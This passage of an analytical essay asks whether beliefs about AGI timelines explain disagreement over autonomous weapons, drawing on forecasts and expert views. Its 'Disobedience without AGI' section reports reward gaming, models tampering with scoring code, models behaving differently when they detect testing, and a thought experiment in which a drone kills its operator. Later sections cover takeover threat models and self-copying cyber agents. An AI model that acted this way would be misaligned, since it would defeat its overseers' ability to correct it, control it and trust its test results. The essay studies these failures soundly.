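| Spring 2026 | Expert panel | AGI for non-physical work, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
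| Spring 2026 | Superforecasters | AGI for non-physical work, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |

The last two rows assume that AGI will arrive, which makes it look closer than the panel thought it was. The panel put the chance of AGI this century at 80 per cent, and the chance of its arriving by 2050, if it does come, at 50 per cent. Multiplied together, these give only a 40 per cent chance by 2050. On the same assumption, the panel gave a 75 per cent chance by 2065, or 60 per cent overall, so the overall chance reached 50 per cent somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough, because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.

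However, the panel has a record of underestimating progress. In an earlier round, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute soon concluded from new results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In the 2026 survey, experts expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success, by the end of the year. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

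Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. About 1,900 of them have answered the question, and their median date for the first general AI system is November 2030.

The early surveys are one case in which the hypothesis may be right even for weapons. In 2012, Human Rights Watch cited experts who expected fully autonomous weapons in 20 to 30 years, between 2032 and 2042. Müller and Bostrom's respondents, surveyed at about the same time, expected human-level AI only slightly later. The weapons experts may have been imagining a machine soldier with nearly human judgment, in which case AGI timelines would have been a sensible guide to when such weapons would arrive. The similar dates could also be a coincidence.

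### The view from late 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that follows AI research closely, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of the group's forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who expected this soonest, gave only an even chance of it happening before 2029.

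They changed their minds because METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. The range is wide and the estimate covers one company, but it measures what matters most to short timelines, which is whether AI is speeding up AI development.

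The group's dates have moved in both directions. In *AI 2027*, the detailed scenario for which the group became known, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were later. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved Kokotajlo's date for this earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group gave its evidence each time and revised its forecasts in response, though a critic could call them unstable.

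Cautious forecasts of AI progress have not been more reliable than optimistic ones recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

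The companies are planning for automated research. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automating AI research could push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down.

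Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's early work on training models from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the starkest warning. In lectures in Toronto in November, reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton also gave a chilling message at the event.

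Christiano has also given estimates for shorter periods. He sees a one-in-three chance that, on the current trajectory, companies could have a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If both figures refer to the same twelve months, they imply that such a system would take over about 30 per cent of the time. He also wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms "right now", even though he sits on OpenAI's board and this would hardly serve the company's interests.

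Many people doubt that AGI is near, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section on these sceptics. But military audiences are hearing the warnings. On 19 November, Defense One's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) said that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. An officer whose argument relies on AGI being remote now has to defend that claim to an audience that has read the opposite.

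### Sorting people by both beliefs

The table sorts five people by when they expected AGI and how they treated autonomous weapons. The hypothesis predicts that all five will be in the top left or the bottom right.

| | Autonomous weapons are a present concern | Sets them aside or puts another danger first |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects AGI soon** | Dario Amodei | Paul Christiano |
| **Expects AGI late, or doubts it** | Andrew Ng, Noel Sharkey | Steven Walker |

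Walker, who ran DARPA, best fits the idea that beliefs about AGI timelines explain the disagreement. In 2018 he thought general AI was a long way off and said that the Pentagon did not see machines doing anything by themselves.

Amodei is in the top left, as the hypothesis predicts, but his argument against fully autonomous weapons does not depend on when he expects AGI. *AI 2027* lists him, as Anthropic's chief executive, among three company heads who had predicted AGI within five years. When he refused to let the Pentagon put Claude in such weapons, however, he argued that present models are too unreliable.

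Ng's views fit the hypothesis less well. He thought evil AI might be centuries away, yet his newsletter warned in 2021 that killer robots, meaning weapons, were already on the march. For Sharkey, a British roboticist who helped start the campaign against such weapons, the absence of AGI was a reason to worry. In 2009 he told New Scientist, in an interview called *Why AI Is a Dangerous Dream*, that he had stopped believing in machine intelligence. He feared robot soldiers because they would be unintelligent and unfeeling.

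Christiano's place is the least certain, because someone who puts takeover first may also worry about weapons. But his description of the danger explains why he puts takeover ahead of weapons. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which he said an AI trying to undermine human control could recruit human allies and play off people with conflicting goals. An ordinary person might not know whether the cause was AI or a government or company abusing it. Such an AI would not need armed robots of its own, at least at first.

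Five well-known people can't represent the whole profession, but surveys allow a rougher test of it. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that about three-quarters of researchers from two machine-learning conferences opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. In a 2022 survey, researchers from the same two conferences forecast human-level AI for about 2060. If roughly half of them expected it later than that, at least a quarter of the field must have both expected AGI late and opposed the weapons, because the two shares add up to 125%. Different people answered the two surveys, and researchers can oppose a weapon without thinking it is near. Still, expecting AGI late did not stop many researchers from objecting.

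Over time, too, opinions about weapons followed news about weapons rather than AGI forecasts. The specialists' date for human-level AI moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. During those years, the UN panel published its account of the Kargu-2 in Libya, and Ng's newsletter treated autonomous weapons as having arrived.

Some speakers also discount killer robots without relying on any AGI date. In the introduction to a policy roundtable, *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues argue that some of AI's biggest effects on peace and security come from trusting algorithms with human choices, rather than from superintelligence or "killer robots". Their argument is about which effects deserve priority, so it would be no stronger or weaker if AGI arrived next year, provided that people were still in charge of armies.

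### Why the same evidence leads to different dates

Forecasters who disagree about AGI have mostly seen the same evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers, found that forecasts from several methods had moved earlier. It also found that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Different definitions of AGI explain only part of the disagreement.

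A deeper cause is how much people trust benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can have long timelines without expecting slower progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks reveal little about progress towards human-level AI. Epoch gives this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away.

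Practitioners who emphasise reliability distrust tests in much the same way. In the roundtable that Horowitz and colleagues introduced, Missy Cummings argued that AI's victories at chess and Go were less impressive than they looked, because a game has a known set of moves, however large, and war does not. She described an image recogniser that correctly identified road vehicles in normal poses but labelled them as a punching bag, a parachute or a bobsleigh when researchers turned them to unusual angles. Someone who thinks such failures are typical of AI has reason both to expect AGI late and to doubt that an autonomous weapon will work.

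That would explain Walker's position better than the hypothesis does. He called AI "fragile", and that view could have led him to both beliefs without either causing the other. It would also explain why forecasters such as Lifland find new benchmark results persuasive but many engineers don't, since an engineer who has watched a system fail in rain wants to see it work in those conditions.

The same distrust of tests can make a person more worried about weapons. In CFR's podcast *Robots That Kill*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who campaigns against killer robots, said that today's computer vision is very easy to fool. He could imagine machines making fewer mistakes than people in 20 or 30 years, but he would still object, because he fears that one programmer could then do what once took an army.

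### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish between inventing new methods, making useful products, and organisations learning to use those products. Laboratory progress can be very fast while adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital, for example, will not let a model take over diagnosis just because it passed a medical exam.

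They also doubt that a very capable system would escape control. They think organisations would not give a system authority over anything important until it had proved reliable in less important work. People also have ways to control a machine that do not depend on its goals being right, such as restricting its access, monitoring it and cutting it off. These precautions are sensible, but competition can lead an organisation to skip them, as the Pentagon's interest in removing barriers to rapid deployment suggests.

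Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is classified and its dynamics are unusual, so citing their essay to show that autonomous weapons are far away misuses it. Their strongest reason for expecting slow adoption, the demand for reliability, is weaker in war, where mistakes often harm someone other than the user. The drones Russia tested in Zaporizhzhia ran on cheap commercial computers, which makes them a fairly normal technology.

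Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (July 2025), argued that people were already adopting AI unusually fast, even in professions such as medicine where errors can do serious harm. He also thought AI could accelerate its own development even if the rest of the economy adopted it slowly. METR's estimate for Anthropic supports him on the second point, since a company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it has trained it, whether or not hospitals adopt it. The estimate is much weaker evidence that armies, banks or schools will change quickly.

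In November 2025, members of the two camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. They still disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, but they agreed that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. Since they agreed on this despite their different timelines, expecting AGI to arrive late is no reason to be relaxed about giving software control of a weapon.

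### Disobedience without AGI

Beliefs about AGI timelines seem more likely to explain the disagreement over machines that turn against people, because such a revolt appears to require AGI. But people who fear a revolt partly fear a machine acting against its makers' wishes, and much simpler systems already do that.

Developers often train a system by giving it a score, and it learns to do whatever raises the score. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game in which players earned points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it outscored human players. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, co-wrote the description.

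Later models have done the same more skilfully. METR reported in 2025 that leading models sometimes tampered with the code that scored their work instead of doing the task. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems can become aware they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. A system can therefore do something its developers would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

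The military version is Colonel Tucker Hamilton's 2023 thought experiment, which early reports presented as a real test. In the scenario, a drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles, but a human operator had the final say. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator because the refusals kept it from earning points. After its trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send the refusals.

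The thought experiment is a sound illustration because its score, like the one in the boat race, left out something that people cared about, but it is not evidence that any military drone has behaved this way. The second part of the story is more useful because it shows that penalising one kind of bad behaviour does not teach a system what its trainers want.

To act out Hamilton's story, a drone would still have to work out that a particular person was the source of the refusals, find that person and foresee that killing them would help. The drones in Ukraine recognise vehicles and fuel tanks, but have no representation of their own chain of command. Engineers could also build a weapon that cannot fire without a signal, whatever its software has learned. The story is a better warning about future general-purpose agents in command software than about the drones that armies have now.

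Christiano and others who fear a loss of control often see it as an extension of these present failures. A weak system that games its score is a nuisance, because someone notices and corrects it, but a much more capable system with the same flaw may hide what it is doing or prevent the correction. On this view, an engineer who works on reliability and a researcher who worries about takeover are studying the same problem in systems of different ability.

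A good objection is that making systems less brittle does not ensure that developers can control them. More training images may fix a brittle recogniser, which fails because it can do too little. But a system that games its score fails because it is good at finding ways to raise it, so greater ability could make the problem worse. Developers may still find and correct gaming as fast as models improve. Christiano expects better graders to help with the next few generations of models, but according to Patel he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

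The continuity is strongest in testing. To estimate how often a weapon will attack the wrong target, a military has to assume that the software behaves the same way in trials as it will in war. For a radar-seeking missile, this assumption mostly holds if the trials are realistic. But a model that can recognise a trial may behave differently in war, even after thousands of correct decisions on a test range. This is an ordinary reliability problem that exists before AGI.

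Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that people could lose control of a dangerous military system without superintelligence. They think military ethicists have focused too much on physical weapons. They compare a rogue tank or drone to an industrial accident, because it runs out of fuel and ammunition. A software agent that a state built to attack power or water systems could copy itself and keep operating. They expect such agents "long before" superintelligence threatens society.

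Their weakest step is the one that would make the agent fully autonomous. They wrote in 2025 that nobody was publicly known to have deployed such an agent, and that a reliable module for planning and directing a whole operation was still only a technical possibility. The technology has since moved closer. Dawn Song, a computer scientist who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote in July 2026 that leading AI agents could find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software. That still falls somewhat short of an agent that survives while governments try to remove it.

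Scharre had a similar worry in 2020, although he disagreed with Stuart Russell about small armed drones. He told the Future of Life Institute that he was "deeply concerned about advanced forms of malware" that could adapt, spread and gather resources, but not at all worried about a system becoming self-aware. He thought people looking for humanlike intelligence might miss the risks from such malware. If he is right, AGI timelines are a poor guide even to when an uncontrolled machine might appear.

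### Which killer robot the hypothesis explains

Beliefs about AGI timelines explain fairly well why Ng and Walker were relaxed about machines turning against people. Both thought human-level AI was far off and gave that as a reason. The inference was reasonable, but its premise has since become much harder to defend, and anyone who still relies on it needs an answer to the forecasts of late 2026.

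Beliefs about AGI timelines explain very little of the disagreement about autonomous weapons. People who thought AGI was far off campaigned against these weapons, which appeared in combat while specialists still expected human-level AI to be decades away. Speakers who call such weapons distant because AGI is distant have usually changed what they mean by "killer robot" mid-argument.
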